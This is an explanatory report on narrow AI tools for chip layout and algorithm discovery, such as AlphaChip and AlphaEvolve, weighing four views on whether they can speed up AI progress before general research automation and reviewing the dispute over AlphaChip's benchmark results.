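# Narrow AI tools for chip design and algorithm discovery, and whether they speed up AI progress

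## Which parts of AI development a specialised tool can improve

Narrow AI tools for chip design and algorithm discovery each do one bounded job in making computer hardware or software. Some arrange the blocks of a chip or simplify its circuits. Others search for faster ways to do calculations that AI systems repeat billions of times. The best-known examples are two Google tools. AlphaChip lays out chips, and AlphaEvolve uses language models to write and improve algorithms.

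These tools attract attention because their makers use them to improve the hardware and software behind AI itself. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system of that name found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres, simplified a circuit in its AI chips and sped up the training of the language model that AlphaEvolve runs on. A better tool can thus help to make a better model, which may in turn make a better tool. This is a feedback loop, in which better AI makes it faster or cheaper to improve AI. People disagree a good deal about how strong the loop is, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing roughly how a modern AI system is built.

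### From chip to capability

An AI model gets its abilities from compute and algorithms. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train models, run them or carry out research experiments. Algorithms are the methods that turn this computing power into a working model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) bases its account of AI progress on the idea that training compute and algorithmic efficiency together determine how capable a model is. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so it doubles when a new method reaches last year's level with half the compute. By one simple measure, the training compute needed to match the 2019 language model GPT-2 at predicting text, efficiency rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

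The compute for most large models comes from graphics processors (GPUs) or from chips that companies design for AI, such as Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Software determines how close a model comes to the chip's rated speed. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular chip. A kernel is a small program that carries out one heavy operation on the chip, such as matrix multiplication. *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs*, a survey by Yu, Zang and colleagues (2026), reports that a few such operations take up most of a language model's running time, and that the quality of the kernels often matters more to overall speed and cost than the hardware's peak performance. Good kernels take a long time to write, and one that suits this year's chip may do poorly on the next, so engineers have to redo much of the work.

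A large AI company owns many chips, and a scheduler divides them among the jobs waiting to run. If the jobs fit together badly, some machines sit idle, wasting their compute. In the last step, training, the developer runs a learning algorithm on thousands of chips for weeks or months.

A specialised tool can improve any of these links. A better chip gives more compute for the same money or electricity, a better kernel or compiler gets more useful work out of chips the company already has, and a better scheduler keeps more of them busy. A better training algorithm needs less compute. A faster kernel could count as either extra compute or a better algorithm; Cunningham and colleagues count kernel efficiency under algorithms. The links also differ in how soon a gain arrives. Engineers can use a new kernel once it passes its tests, whereas an improved circuit has to wait for the next chip.

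### The stages of chip design

A chip goes through eight stages on its way from an idea to a working part:

1. In the specification, architects set out what the chip must do, how fast, and within what limits of power and cost.
2. Engineers then describe the chip's logic in code at the register-transfer level (RTL), before anything has a physical position.
3. Verification checks, largely by simulation, that this code does what the specification demands.
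4. Logic synthesis translates the RTL into a netlist, which lists the chip's logic gates and the connections between them.
5. Floorplanning decides where the large blocks go, and placement then finds positions for the far more numerous small cells.
6. Routing draws the metal wires that connect everything.
7. At tape-out, the design team sends the finished design to the factory.
8. Production turns the design into physical chips, which the manufacturer tests and packages.

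In practice, the stages overlap and can repeat, as verification continues through the later ones and a routing problem can send engineers back to the floorplan. *AutoEDA* (2025), a paper on automating the design software, groups floorplanning, placement and routing as physical design. It describes physical design and logic synthesis as the most complex and specialised parts of the process.

The physical steps differ greatly in scale. *Trinity* (2026), a paper on floorplanning, reports that floorplanning typically moves tens to a few hundred blocks, while placement moves between 100,000 and ten million cells and routing handles about as many connections. AlphaChip does macro placement, which means placing memory and other large blocks whose shapes are already fixed.

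Engineers judge the resulting chip by its power, performance and area (PPA), meaning how much electricity it uses, how fast it runs and how much silicon it takes up. None of these is fully known at the floorplanning stage. *Trinity* describes floorplanners as aiming mostly for short wires and a compact outline, with further goals such as timing and congestion considered along the way. A floorplan with short wires may therefore still produce a chip with disappointing PPA, which matters for any tool that scores floorplans automatically.

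### Narrow tools and general research automation

A narrow tool is an AI system applied to one bounded task, such as placing blocks on a chip, with a fixed, automatic measure of success. General research automation is AI that can do most of the work of AI researchers, including choosing problems and judging results. Cunningham and colleagues use the related term "R&D automatability" for the point at which AI on its own can make improvements as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. They add that a company might still employ researchers after this point, because of regulation or because new technology spreads slowly.

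A program that places blocks on a chip is plainly a narrow tool. AlphaChip optimises a layout but, as Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* points out, does not invent the chip's architecture. People decide what the chip is for and what counts as a good layout.

A language model inside a search loop is less obviously a narrow tool, because the model itself is general. The Gemini models that drive AlphaEvolve can also summarise a report or answer questions about history, but the loop uses them only to search for better programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes two main components. The generator, which is the language model, alters some of the better programs found so far. The evaluator, an automatic test that the user typically provides, scores each candidate and determines which ones survive. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* calls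 the product a "specialized AI coding agent" and says the user must supply working code and the measures by which to improve it. AlphaEvolve therefore counts as a narrow tool, though it may apply to an unusually wide range of problems. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), claims that it can work on any problem whose solution is an algorithm that a machine can check.

The hardest case to classify is a general coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which reads, writes and runs code and can take on almost any programming job. Yu and colleagues include such agents in their survey because they too can refine a kernel over many rounds. If an engineer gives the agent a slow kernel, a correctness test and a timer, and asks for a faster version, the agent meets the definition of a narrow tool for that job. If the engineer instead asks it to find out why the company's models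 are improving too slowly and decide what to do about it, the task has no fixed measure of success and belongs to research in general.

The definition above classifies a gain by the task, whichever program performed it. This complicates the question of whether narrow tools will speed up AI *before* general research automation arrives. If a general agent improves a kernel, the gain counts as narrow, yet it may have become possible only because general-purpose AI got better. Answering the question therefore requires looking at which system did the work as well as what the work was.

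### Why these tasks suit machines

To search for a faster kernel, the system proposes a new version of the code, compiles it and runs it on the chip. The evaluator compares the output with that of a trusted version and measures the running time. The system discards any version that gives a wrong answer, losing only a little computing time, and uses versions that are both correct and faster as starting points for further attempts. No step has to wait for a person, so the system can repeat the cycle thousands of times.

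In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Wei describes AlphaEvolve as a very clever form of guess-and-check and lists five properties that make a task suitable for this approach. People agree on what a good solution is, each solution can be checked in seconds, and many can be checked at once. The score also closely tracks a solution's real quality and comes in degrees, so imperfect solutions can be ranked. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a similar point in a passage that Willison (2025) reposted. He wrote that the system needs to be able to start afresh, make many attempts efficiently and receive a reward for success.

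Kernels do well on all of Wei's properties. Floorplans do somewhat worse, because an evaluator that must return a score in seconds can measure wire length but can only estimate the results of later design stages. The score is therefore a proxy for what engineers care about, and a long enough search may find layouts that do well only on that proxy.

Wei notes that a search for a better algorithm has another advantage in that it needs only one good answer to one problem. The method that finds this answer can be useless on other problems, whereas machine learning normally has to produce a system that can handle new cases.

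Wei also makes a much bolder claim, which he calls verifier's law, that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. His main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed. But hard-to-check benchmarks rarely become popular, as he notes, so this record contains few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. It supports the modest view that easy checking helps a great deal, but doesn't show that easy checking is enough.

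Choosing a research direction has almost none of the five properties. When a laboratory decides whether to commit next year's compute to a new model architecture, its researchers may disagree about what success would look like. A small trial is feasible but may mislead them about how the architecture behaves at full size, and a full-size trial takes so much time and compute that they can run very few. Wei's example is a new diet, which anyone can propose in a moment but would take years to test. Cunningham and colleagues accordingly expect AI to speed up work that is easy to verify, such as making models less costly to run, more than the design of new architectures. They base this on reasoning from first principles and would like someone to measure it.

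Narrow tasks also need judgement, because someone has to turn a vague wish into a problem that a machine can score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve on mathematics, found that experts put significant effort into this over many months. They would start a search, look at its early results, discover a constraint they had forgotten to state, and revise the goal. This human work may take much longer than the machine's part, which may take days.

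### Computers that design computers

Engineers have used computers to design computers since the 1950s. The software for this is called electronic design automation (EDA), and today's chip designers depend on it at almost every stage. *Design Automation in IBM* (Case, Correia and colleagues, 1981) dates the company's first such system to 1958, when IBM began tracking engineering changes by computer. Programs that worked out the wiring between circuits soon followed, and later ones placed components and simulated the logic. According to EEJournal, an early program called BLADES, which ran on an IBM 704 and controlled a wiring machine directly, cut the time needed to make a circuit board from a month to a day or two.

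The IBM engineers also recorded which computers ran the design software for each generation of hardware. For the first transistor generation, the software ran on the 704 and 705. A typical large machine of that generation, the 7094 II, had about 9,000 logic circuits. The 7094 then ran the design software for the next generation, in which a large machine had about 90,000 circuits. In the generation after that, a large machine had 460,000. Case and colleagues say this growth was possible only because computers helped to design their successors.

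This loop produced decades of rapid but not runaway progress. Chips became more complicated as fast as the tools improved. According to *1966*, the Computer History Museum's page on early design software, later advances such as logic synthesis allowed designers' productivity "to keep pace" with that complexity. The number of people at work also grew. Cunningham and colleagues cite research on industries from farming to semiconductors which found that steady progress has required an ever-increasing research effort. This history shows that such feedback loops are not new, but it doesn't tell us how strong the loop will be with AI in it, because the older software followed fixed procedures and could not write new algorithms.

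People arguing about "recursive self-improvement" often overlook this point. Cunningham and Parker Whitfill discuss the phrase in a research note for METR, an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems. They observe that some writers use it for any feedback from AI to its own improvement, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for a process that needs no humans. People who agree on the facts may therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

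Self-sustaining acceleration is a more useful term. It means progress that speeds up through its own effects while outside inputs, such as human labour and compute, stay fixed. Suppose a tool makes training 1 per cent more efficient, and its owner uses the saving to train a slightly better model. If the better model takes longer to find the next 1 per cent, because the easy savings have gone, progress slows down. If it takes the same time, progress continues at the old rate. The acceleration is self-sustaining only if each improvement takes less time than the last, without additional researchers or chips. A tool can be well worth its cost even if it doesn't lead to this kind of acceleration.

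Researchers try to work out which case applies by using takeoff models, quantitative models of how fast AI capabilities grow once AI contributes to its own development. Cunningham and Whitfill built one with seven other economists. In their note for METR, they write that the most uncertain relationship in the model is how much a more capable AI system raises the rate of algorithmic progress.

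## Four views on whether specialised tools can speed up AI first

Because that relationship is so uncertain, people expect very different things of the same tools. Some think specialised tools can produce a lasting speed-up in AI progress. Others accept the gains but expect them to run out. Still others doubt that the most famous gains are real, and some think little will change until AI can do research in general. A person can hold more than one of these views.

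### Specialised tools can drive the acceleration

The broadest version of this view is older than today's language models. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) proposed thinking of AI as a collection of services, each of which performs a task such as translating a text or testing a program. He called the end point "comprehensive AI services", a range so wide that it includes developing new services. He argued against the idea that an intelligence explosion would come from a single general agent rewriting itself.

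Drexler argues that advances in AI will let people automate and speed up all human tasks, bit by bit. Since the parts of AI research that nobody has automated yet are human tasks, he concludes that these advances will let people automate and speed up all of AI research. The first claim is an assumption, as he acknowledges, and it already contains most of the conclusion. His more original claim is that the feedback loop runs through the whole process of research and development, as better tools help people and other tools to build the next ones, and no system has to modify itself. He thinks a self-modifying general agent would be strictly harder to build, and so would not lie on the shortest path to an intelligence explosion.

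In 2019, Drexler could already point to programs that searched for good training settings, better learning rules for neural networks, and better network architectures. People still had to define the space that each program searched, and he expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time. Even so, he thought fairly narrow search could greatly speed up building and testing people's ideas and combining them with existing technology. He warned that anyone who looked only at the distant prospect of full automation would miss how partial automation can speed up automation itself.

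Drexler's model gives no reason to expect a fast loop, because he says it assumes nothing about how quickly, or in what order, research tasks become automated. Many of his services also fall outside the definition of a narrow tool. Interpreting a person's request, for example, has no fixed, automatic measure of success. A complete set of his services would amount to general research automation, assembled from parts. His claim that AI development does not need a general agent leaves open whether it needs general automation.

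Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler judged that his abstract model still fitted reality quite well, although language models had turned out very different from anything he had anticipated. A single language model can now fill many of the roles his report listed as separate services.

Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who led the AlphaChip project at Google, make a more specific case about hardware. The company they founded to act on it, Ricursive Intelligence (2025), announced that it aims to create a loop in which AI models design chips and those chips train better AI models. In *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, an interview with their investor Sequoia Capital, they argue that chips take years to design while AI methods change much faster, so engineers can do little to design chips and models for each other.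 If chip design took far less time, engineers could develop the two together, and each generation of AI would help produce the hardware for the next.

Faster design would also change which chips are worth making. According to Infobae, Goldie told the TechCrunch Disrupt conference in October 2026 that a company has to be extremely selective if each new design takes six months to two years. If a design took a week, companies could order custom chips for many more uses. She expects demand for compute to grow at least 10,000-fold within five years, and argues that building more data centres cannot meet that demand without more efficient chips.

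Ricursive's founders don't expect language models to do all of this. Mirhoseini says that much of chip design has little to do with language or code. It involves arranging huge networks of connected parts under many physical constraints. She thinks this requires fast, specialised optimisers that language models can use alongside their own work. Ricursive is therefore a test of whether specialised tools matter.

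The weakest premise, which Goldie put most strongly in a statement carried by SVDaily, is that "the pace of AI progress is dictated by hardware." Hardware matters a great deal, but algorithms have also become far more efficient, and a company can run a better algorithm on the chips it already owns. Designing chips faster also doesn't speed up their manufacture.

Investors have put a lot of money behind the idea. Sequoia led Ricursive's first round of $35 million, which valued the company at $750 million at its launch in December 2025. Less than two months later, according to SVDaily, Lightspeed Venture Partners led a $300 million round at a $4 billion valuation, with Nvidia's venture arm among the investors. At that point the company had no commercial chip or public benchmarks, as CIOL's *Ricursive’s $4B Valuation Tests Investor Faith in AI-Designed Chips* pointed out, and its case rested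 largely on the founders' earlier work. The founders hoped to release a first product within a year. Infobae reported from the October conference that Ricursive had announced no new contracts with manufacturers and no dates for mass production.

Ricursive released a language model on 4 November 2026, according to TrustList's *Ripple-65B Preview* (2026). In *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model*, the company describes it as a general-purpose variant of the model that powers its chip design platform. Ricursive puts the full development cost at $32 million and reports a high score on a test of coding agents. It also claims that changes to the training recipe cut the compute needed for a given level of coding performance by a factor of up to 16, compared with an existing open recipe and measured on a much smaller model. Several of those changes came from other groups'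 published work, and the last was a new dataset containing much more code. All these figures are the company's own, and none concerns chips. The public evidence that Ricursive can speed up chip design is still mostly the record of AlphaChip, which the company's founders say Google used in four generations of TPU.

### The gains are real but bounded

Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, both of METR, accept that AI agents already improve on the best human results in some heavily studied optimisation problems, but they question how far those improvements go. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), they compare an agent to a robot that can pick only the lower apples on a tree. It picks them quickly and cheaply, and may find some that people had missed, but then it has to stop until someone builds a taller robot.

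They estimate the value of these gains by asking how much skilled human work would have produced them. For March 2026 they put it at about a week in one passage and around a month in another, so the estimate is rough. They are clearer that running the agent a second time won't yield another week's worth of progress, because the first run has already found most of what the agent could find.

Cunningham and Shetty observe that standard models treat AI as either multiplying the output of human researchers or replacing them, and that in both cases a better AI makes progress permanently faster. In their own model, each new generation of agents produces a jump, after which progress returns to roughly the rate that people can sustain. The limit applies to each generation separately, so a series of generations could still make a lot of progress. They do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration,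 which would follow if each generation improved its successor by more than the previous one had.

The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert reached a similar conclusion from his experience of how laboratories train language models. In *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay in his newsletter Interconnects, he lists three conditions for recursive self-improvement. The loop must be closed, so that models can keep producing better models. Each model must bring a bigger improvement than the last. And the loop must keep running without losing efficiency. Lambert thinks that models are becoming central to AI development but that friction undermines all three conditions. He expects that, in hindsight, progress will look closer to a straight line than to an exponential curve.

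Lambert's complaint most relevant to narrow tools is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents do well when they have one number to improve, such as a model's error on a test set. But a model with a lower error is not always more useful to its users, and the best researchers have to make many ideas work together while watching many measures at once. He estimates that over 90 per cent of the difficulty in post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant, lies in gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance without making the model worse at other tasks. He also recalls the excitement about automated searches for architectures and training settings during his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, but says it never changed his job. These searches belonged to the same family of methods that Drexler cited as signs of accelerating research.

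His next friction is that adding more agents brings less and less. One researcher can direct three or four agents profitably. Some can direct 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. Lambert illustrates the limit with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a share *p* of some work can run in parallel on *n* agents, and the rest cannot, then

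speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*).

Suppose agents can take on 90 per cent of a research project while the other 10 per cent depends on one person's judgement. Thirty agents then make the project 7.7 times as fast, 300 agents make it 9.7 times as fast, and no number of agents can make it more than ten times as fast.

The third source of friction is political, because research leaders decide who gets compute. Lambert doubts that they will give billions of dollars' worth to AI systems working alone, although he thinks this will slow progress only slightly. All three sources of friction reflect what Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen called the complexity brake, the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder.

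Lambert's account is persuasive about how laboratories work now, but he measures none of these losses. He quotes a fall in patents per head since the nineteenth century as support, but this is very weak evidence about machine learning. His argument about parallel agents also depends on people continuing to set the tasks. He expects AI systems that take over setting the tasks to run into the same limit, but doesn't explain why they would. He does think AI will automate engineering and much basic model research, including some decisions about architecture, and that 2026 will feel like a huge step. But he doubts that this will produce the new approaches that he thinks a real take-off needs.

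### The best-known claims are not established

Both of the views above assume that the reported gains are real. Igor Markov, a specialist in chip design software and former professor at the University of Michigan, disputes the gains reported for AlphaChip. Google first published the method in *Nature* in 2021, then named it AlphaChip in September 2024 and described its layouts as "superhuman". Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar* quotes Markov as saying that the 2024 announcement left the main concerns about the *Nature* paper unanswered. He considers AlphaChip's layouts no better than those of a much older optimisation method, and says commercial software works far faster.

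Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, is more cautious. He told the magazine that other researchers have been unable to verify Google's claims, but that this does not justify calling them wrong. He objects that Google could have published results on public benchmarks and chose not to. The magazine asked Google for such results and did not receive them.

Both positions rest on the principle that a gain should count only if outsiders can compare it with the best existing alternative. Google's use of AlphaChip in its own products does not meet this standard. If a commercial program would have produced an equally good layout, AlphaChip did not speed up AI progress, however many chips it helped to lay out. Markov contrasts AlphaChip with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which many academic groups have validated through an open competition.

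Goldie and Mirhoseini reply that the engineers with the most at stake were persuaded. Each block of a TPU belongs to a person or team who takes the blame if something goes wrong, and Goldie says these engineers would choose an AI layout over their own only if it was better on every measure. Their choices are some evidence, since a mistake in a finished chip is very expensive, but outsiders cannot inspect the comparisons, and the engineers may not have compared the AI layouts with those from the strongest competing tool. Goldie adds that the angriest critics had developed earlier methods, and Mirhoseini compares the reaction to what happens whenever AI enters an established field, but the critics' motives don't affect whether their measurements are right.

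Markov and Vardi were talking about AlphaChip, so their comments don't show that they doubt every narrow tool. Their standard applies to other tools too, but other results may meet it easily. For example, anyone with the right hardware can time a published kernel against competing ones, whereas a layout for an unreleased chip is harder to check because it contains trade secrets.

### General research automation decides the matter

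Another view is that the gains from narrow tools will be too small to affect the outcome much before more capable AI arrives. Somebody using narrow tools still has to choose the problem, design the experiment and interpret the results. AI that could do these things as well could also write the kernels and tune the training settings, so it would provide everything that narrow tools offer and much more. It could also run in very many copies.

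Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a newsletter essay about the automation of AI research, predicts that the effective workforce of each leading laboratory will grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, nearly all of it AI. To illustrate the possible effect, the essay imagines a laboratory with 1,000 technical staff, of whom 800 look for improvements within the current approach to AI and 200 look for new approaches. It starts from a statement by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that a laboratory's efficiency improves about fourfold a year. If gains rose in proportion to the number of researchers, a tenfold increase in researchers would make that fortyfold.

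The author considers this unlikely, because the human researchers may already have been finding most of the practical gains. Automation might instead double the annual gain, raise it by a fifth, or only find the same improvements sooner. The 200 people looking for new approaches could test their ideas much faster, but the author gives no figure for how much that would help. So even a workforce this large might face the same diminishing returns that Cunningham and Shetty describe for today's agents.

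The essay does not compare general automation with narrow tools, but one of its observations supports the case for narrow tools. It describes AI research as mostly a laborious search for small gains. If so, a tool that can only do this kind of search may still cover a large part of the work. Current models, according to the essay, are also very bad at coming up with interesting hypotheses, but it raises the question of whether this matters if a brilliant researcher has many automated assistants to test ideas. Such a laboratory would fall between narrow tools and general research automation.

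Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth have both helped build well-known takeoff models that bear indirectly on this question. Cunningham and Shetty place these among the models that begin once AI can match human researchers, when the cost of compute determines how many AI researchers a company can run. Such models leave out the period in which narrow tools might matter most. This can be a sensible way to study what happens later, and a modeller can use it without believing that narrow tools contribute little. Cunningham and Shetty think these models fit the present awkwardly, because AI already contributes to AI research on its own but cannot replace the researchers.

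### Which views fit together

Markov could be right about AlphaChip while Cunningham and Shetty are right about agents that optimise code. Someone sceptical about chip layout would then accept fewer gains as real, each of them bounded. The view that these gains are bounded is also compatible with the belief that general research automation matters most: narrow tools would speed up the tasks they can do, and the large change would come when AI could do the rest. Lambert's view differs slightly, because he thinks friction will slow even very capable research agents.

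Drexler and those who stress general automation both expect the largest effects once AI can do nearly all research tasks. Unlike them, Drexler expects a growing collection of AI services to speed up research well before the collection is complete, and he thinks a general agent is unnecessary even once it is complete.

Ricursive's founders and Markov disagree most sharply, because Markov criticises the main public evidence for the founders' method. Even if he is right that AlphaChip works poorly, chip design could still be a serious bottleneck, and a later tool from Ricursive or anyone else might relieve it. Drexler's argument doesn't depend on AlphaChip.

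The bounded view also conflicts with any claim that narrow tools alone can produce self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and Shetty allow for a series of ever-larger jumps only if enough easy improvements remain for each new generation to find, so an optimist has to explain why enough would remain.

### Where they part

Part of the disagreement is about whether the evidence is sound. Vardi treats a company's report about its own product as a claim that still needs checking. Goldie and Mirhoseini give much more weight to the decisions of the engineers who used the tool. Public comparisons with strong alternatives could settle the question for any particular tool.

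People who accept the same result may still disagree about how much of the total work it affects. Cunningham and Shetty cite Google's report that AlphaEvolve made an important kernel 23 per cent faster. If that kernel accounted for a tenth of a training run's time, the run would take only about 2 per cent less time. AI research may not speed up by the same amount, since researchers may be waiting for something other than training runs.

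Hardware delays affect Ricursive's case far more than the others. A chip design has to pass rigorous physical checks before a manufacturer such as TSMC or Samsung will make it, and producing the chip in quantity then takes more time. Cutting design time to a week would not shorten either of these steps.

Whether the gains persist depends on whether solving one problem makes the next easier or harder. Ricursive's founders expect better chips to lead to better models, and better models to lead to better chips. Lambert expects the losses to grow as people apply more agents and compute to a problem. Repeating the same search with successive generations of models would show whether the gains from each generation are getting larger.

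Narrow tools already exist, so in one sense they have arrived before general research automation. The disagreement is over whether they can noticeably speed up AI progress before general research automation does.

The views also imply different ways of measuring progress. Cunningham and Shetty point out that most models describe the state of the technology with a single number, so a 1 per cent gain from tidying up slow code counts the same as a 1 per cent gain from a new training method. Their method tracks the improvements that agents can reach separately from those they can't. Under this method, an agent that uses up the easy gains has made AI better without making the next discovery easier to find.

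## Whether AlphaChip lays out chips better than existing methods

Much of the dispute over AlphaChip concerns tests by researchers outside Google, who ran the public version on open designs and found that it usually did worse than older methods. Several of their objections are about particular steps of the program.

### How AlphaChip places components

*Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020) described the method four years before Google named it AlphaChip. The program works on one section of a TPU, called a block, at a time. Each block holds up to a few hundred macros (memories and other large components) and millions of standard cells (small logic gates).

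AlphaChip starts from the netlist, which it treats as a graph with components as nodes and the connections between them as edges. Since millions of nodes would be too many, a separate program first groups the standard cells into a few thousand clusters. AlphaChip also divides the surface of the block into a grid, with about 30 rows and 30 columns on average.

A neural network then turns the graph into numbers the rest of the program can use. It gives each component a short list of numbers based on its type, size and position. In each round, it updates every connection's numbers from the two components at its ends, then every component's numbers from the average of its connections. After several rounds, a component's numbers also reflect the circuit around it. To find a network that picked up the right features, the researchers trained it on 10,000 example layouts of five blocks to predict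 their wirelength and congestion.

AlphaChip places the macros one at a time, starting with the largest. For each macro, the network assigns a probability to every cell of the grid, and the program rules out positions that would cause an overlap or overcrowding. After the last macro is placed, a much older method places the clusters of standard cells. It treats connections as springs that pull components together, and it pushes overlapping components apart.

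Only then does the program receive a score. This is reinforcement learning: the program makes many attempts and adjusts its network so that choices which led to good scores become more likely. It needs hundreds of thousands of attempts, while a commercial design tool can take many hours to evaluate a single layout. AlphaChip therefore relies on a quick estimate called the proxy cost:

proxy cost = wirelength + *a* × density + *b* × congestion

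Density measures how tightly the components are packed, and congestion measures how heavily the wires load the busiest parts of the grid. A lower proxy cost is better, so the reward is the negative of the proxy cost. The weights *a* and *b* have changed over time. In 2020 the researchers set *b* to 0.01 and treated density as a fixed limit instead of a term in the sum. The outside tests described below used 0.5 for both weights.

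The wirelength term uses half-perimeter wirelength, a standard way to estimate wire length without routing the wires. For each group of connected points, the program finds the smallest rectangle that contains them all and adds its width to its height. Suppose a wire has to connect points at (1, 1), (4, 2) and (2, 5). The rectangle is 3 wide and 4 high, so the estimate is 7. Moving the third point down to (2, 3) cuts the height to 2 and the estimate to 5. But the component at that point probably has other connections, and the move may lengthen those. The program therefore adds up the estimates for all the connections in the block and looks for positions that keep the total low.

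Unlike most layout methods, AlphaChip can learn from earlier blocks. After pre-training on a set of blocks, it can produce a rough layout of a new block in under a second and improve it over a few hours of further training, called fine-tuning.

### What Google has claimed

The 2020 preprint compared AlphaChip, pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks, with other methods on five new blocks. These included RePlAce, an academic program that models components as electric charges that repel each other, and Google's chip design team, who had refined their layouts over several weeks. The researchers fixed the macros where each method had put them and let a commercial tool place the standard cells. The table gives the resulting total wirelength and the worst timing violation, meaning how far the slowest signal misses its deadline, in picoseconds (trillionths of a second).

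| Block | Worst violation: RePlAce | Worst violation: humans | Worst violation: AlphaChip | Wire (m): RePlAce | Wire (m): humans | Wire (m): AlphaChip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 374 | 136 | 84 | 52.14 | 51.12 | 51.29 |
| 2 | 97 | 75 | 59 | 61.07 | 62.92 | 59.11 |
| 3 | 193 | 18 | 11 | 18.84 | 20.74 | 20.80 |
| 4 | 58 | 58 | 52 | 27.37 | 29.16 | 28.50 |
| 5 | 156 | 107 | 68 | 31.83 | 37.99 | 36.59 |

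AlphaChip's worst timing violation was the smallest on every block, and it used 2.8 per cent less wire than the human designers across the five blocks combined. But the human layouts had smaller total timing violations than AlphaChip's on three of the five. RePlAce used the least wire on three blocks, but Mirhoseini and colleagues judged three of its five layouts unusable because of timing or congestion.

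The preprint also reported that AlphaChip beat simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s. Annealing starts with a layout and makes random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps every change that helps and, early on, some that hurt, so that it doesn't get stuck. On the same five blocks, its layouts had 14.4 per cent more wire and 24.1 per cent more congestion than AlphaChip's, by the quick estimates.

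A paper published in *Nature* in June 2021 claimed that AlphaChip could produce a layout in under six hours that was at least comparable to a human one on all key measures. At the Hot Chips conference in 2023, Google said that AlphaChip took 24 hours to lay out one block, while human designers took six to eight person-weeks, and that AlphaChip's layout used about 3 per cent less wire. Of 37 blocks, Google rated AlphaChip's layout better on 26, equal on 7 and worse on 4.

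Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) give the fullest public account of AlphaChip's use in *That Chip Has Sailed*, a reply to their critics. They count 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, which Google sent to the factory in August 2020, 15 in the v5p a year later, 25 in the Trillium chip of October 2022, and seven in Google's Axion processor. They add that the chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its own designs.

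### Whether Google chose weak opponents

Critics first objected to how Google had set up the rival methods it compared with AlphaChip. In 2022, a second group of Google researchers, with outside co-authors, wrote a paper called *Stronger Baselines*. They gave simulated annealing two more kinds of move and a better starting layout, and reported that it then usually beat AlphaChip in less time. They also said that RePlAce had done badly because Google fed it clusters of cells, although it was designed to handle cells individually.

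Google did not publish the paper. Goldie and colleagues say that an internal committee found that its experiments did not support its conclusions, and that AlphaChip beat the improved annealing when run with scripts they gave the committee. Both sides used Google's private code and blocks, so outsiders cannot tell who was right.

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) at the University of California, San Diego, then ran Google's released code on three open processor designs, each in an older 45-nanometre and a newer 12-nanometre manufacturing technology. Google's TPU blocks used still newer technology, below 7 nanometres. A macro placer sold by Cadence, a large maker of chip design software, gave the best results, followed by simulated annealing and then AlphaChip. A chip designer from IBM also beat AlphaChip. AlphaChip beat RePlAce, but by much less than Google had reported.

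These tests became Markov's main evidence against AlphaChip. *The False Dawn* (Markov, 2023) combined them with the results of *Stronger Baselines*, and *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (Markov, 2024) is its journal version. Goldie and colleagues object that Markov presented *Stronger Baselines* as a separate evaluation without saying that he co-wrote it. They also say that he failed to disclose his job at Synopsys, which sells competing software, although his biography in the preprint lists it. His authorship matters more than his job, because it means the San Diego tests are the only evaluation by people outside both Google's group and Markov's.

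Markov also cites a 2023 open contest on placing macros, in which the top six teams used conventional optimisation without machine learning. Google did not enter, so the contest shows that conventional methods are good but is weak evidence about AlphaChip. Patrick Madden of Binghamton University told Communications of the ACM that Google's method used 35 per cent more wire than RePlAce on average over 18 chips, while simulated annealing used 17 per cent more. His comparison also calls for caution, because his figures for AlphaChip came from the San Diego group's runs, in which it had no pre-training.

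### Whether the 2023 tests were fair

Goldie and colleagues reply that the San Diego group did not really test their method. Their main complaint is that the group skipped pre-training, which they compare to judging the Go program AlphaGo by a version that had never seen a game. They also say the group used 26 processes to collect experience, compared with 512 in the *Nature* work, and 8 graphics processors instead of 16. They read the training curves as showing that at least four of the six runs stopped before the program had finished learning. They also argue that designs in older technologies behave differently, so the weights in the proxy cost may need adjusting.

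The San Diego group had reasons for some of these choices. Google had not released a pre-trained model at the time, and it said in its instructions that training from scratch gave results as good as those in the paper. Markov adds that Google found little gain in quality from pre-training on varied blocks in its follow-up work. But a test without pre-training could not show how well a pre-trained AlphaChip would do.

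Google released a pre-trained model in August 2024. Cheng and colleagues then repeated and extended their earlier work in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a peer-reviewed journal accepted in December 2025. They fine-tuned Google's model on every design, raised the number of data-collection processes to 256, and trained for twice as long. They also added designs in 7-nanometre technology, including the one block Google had made public.

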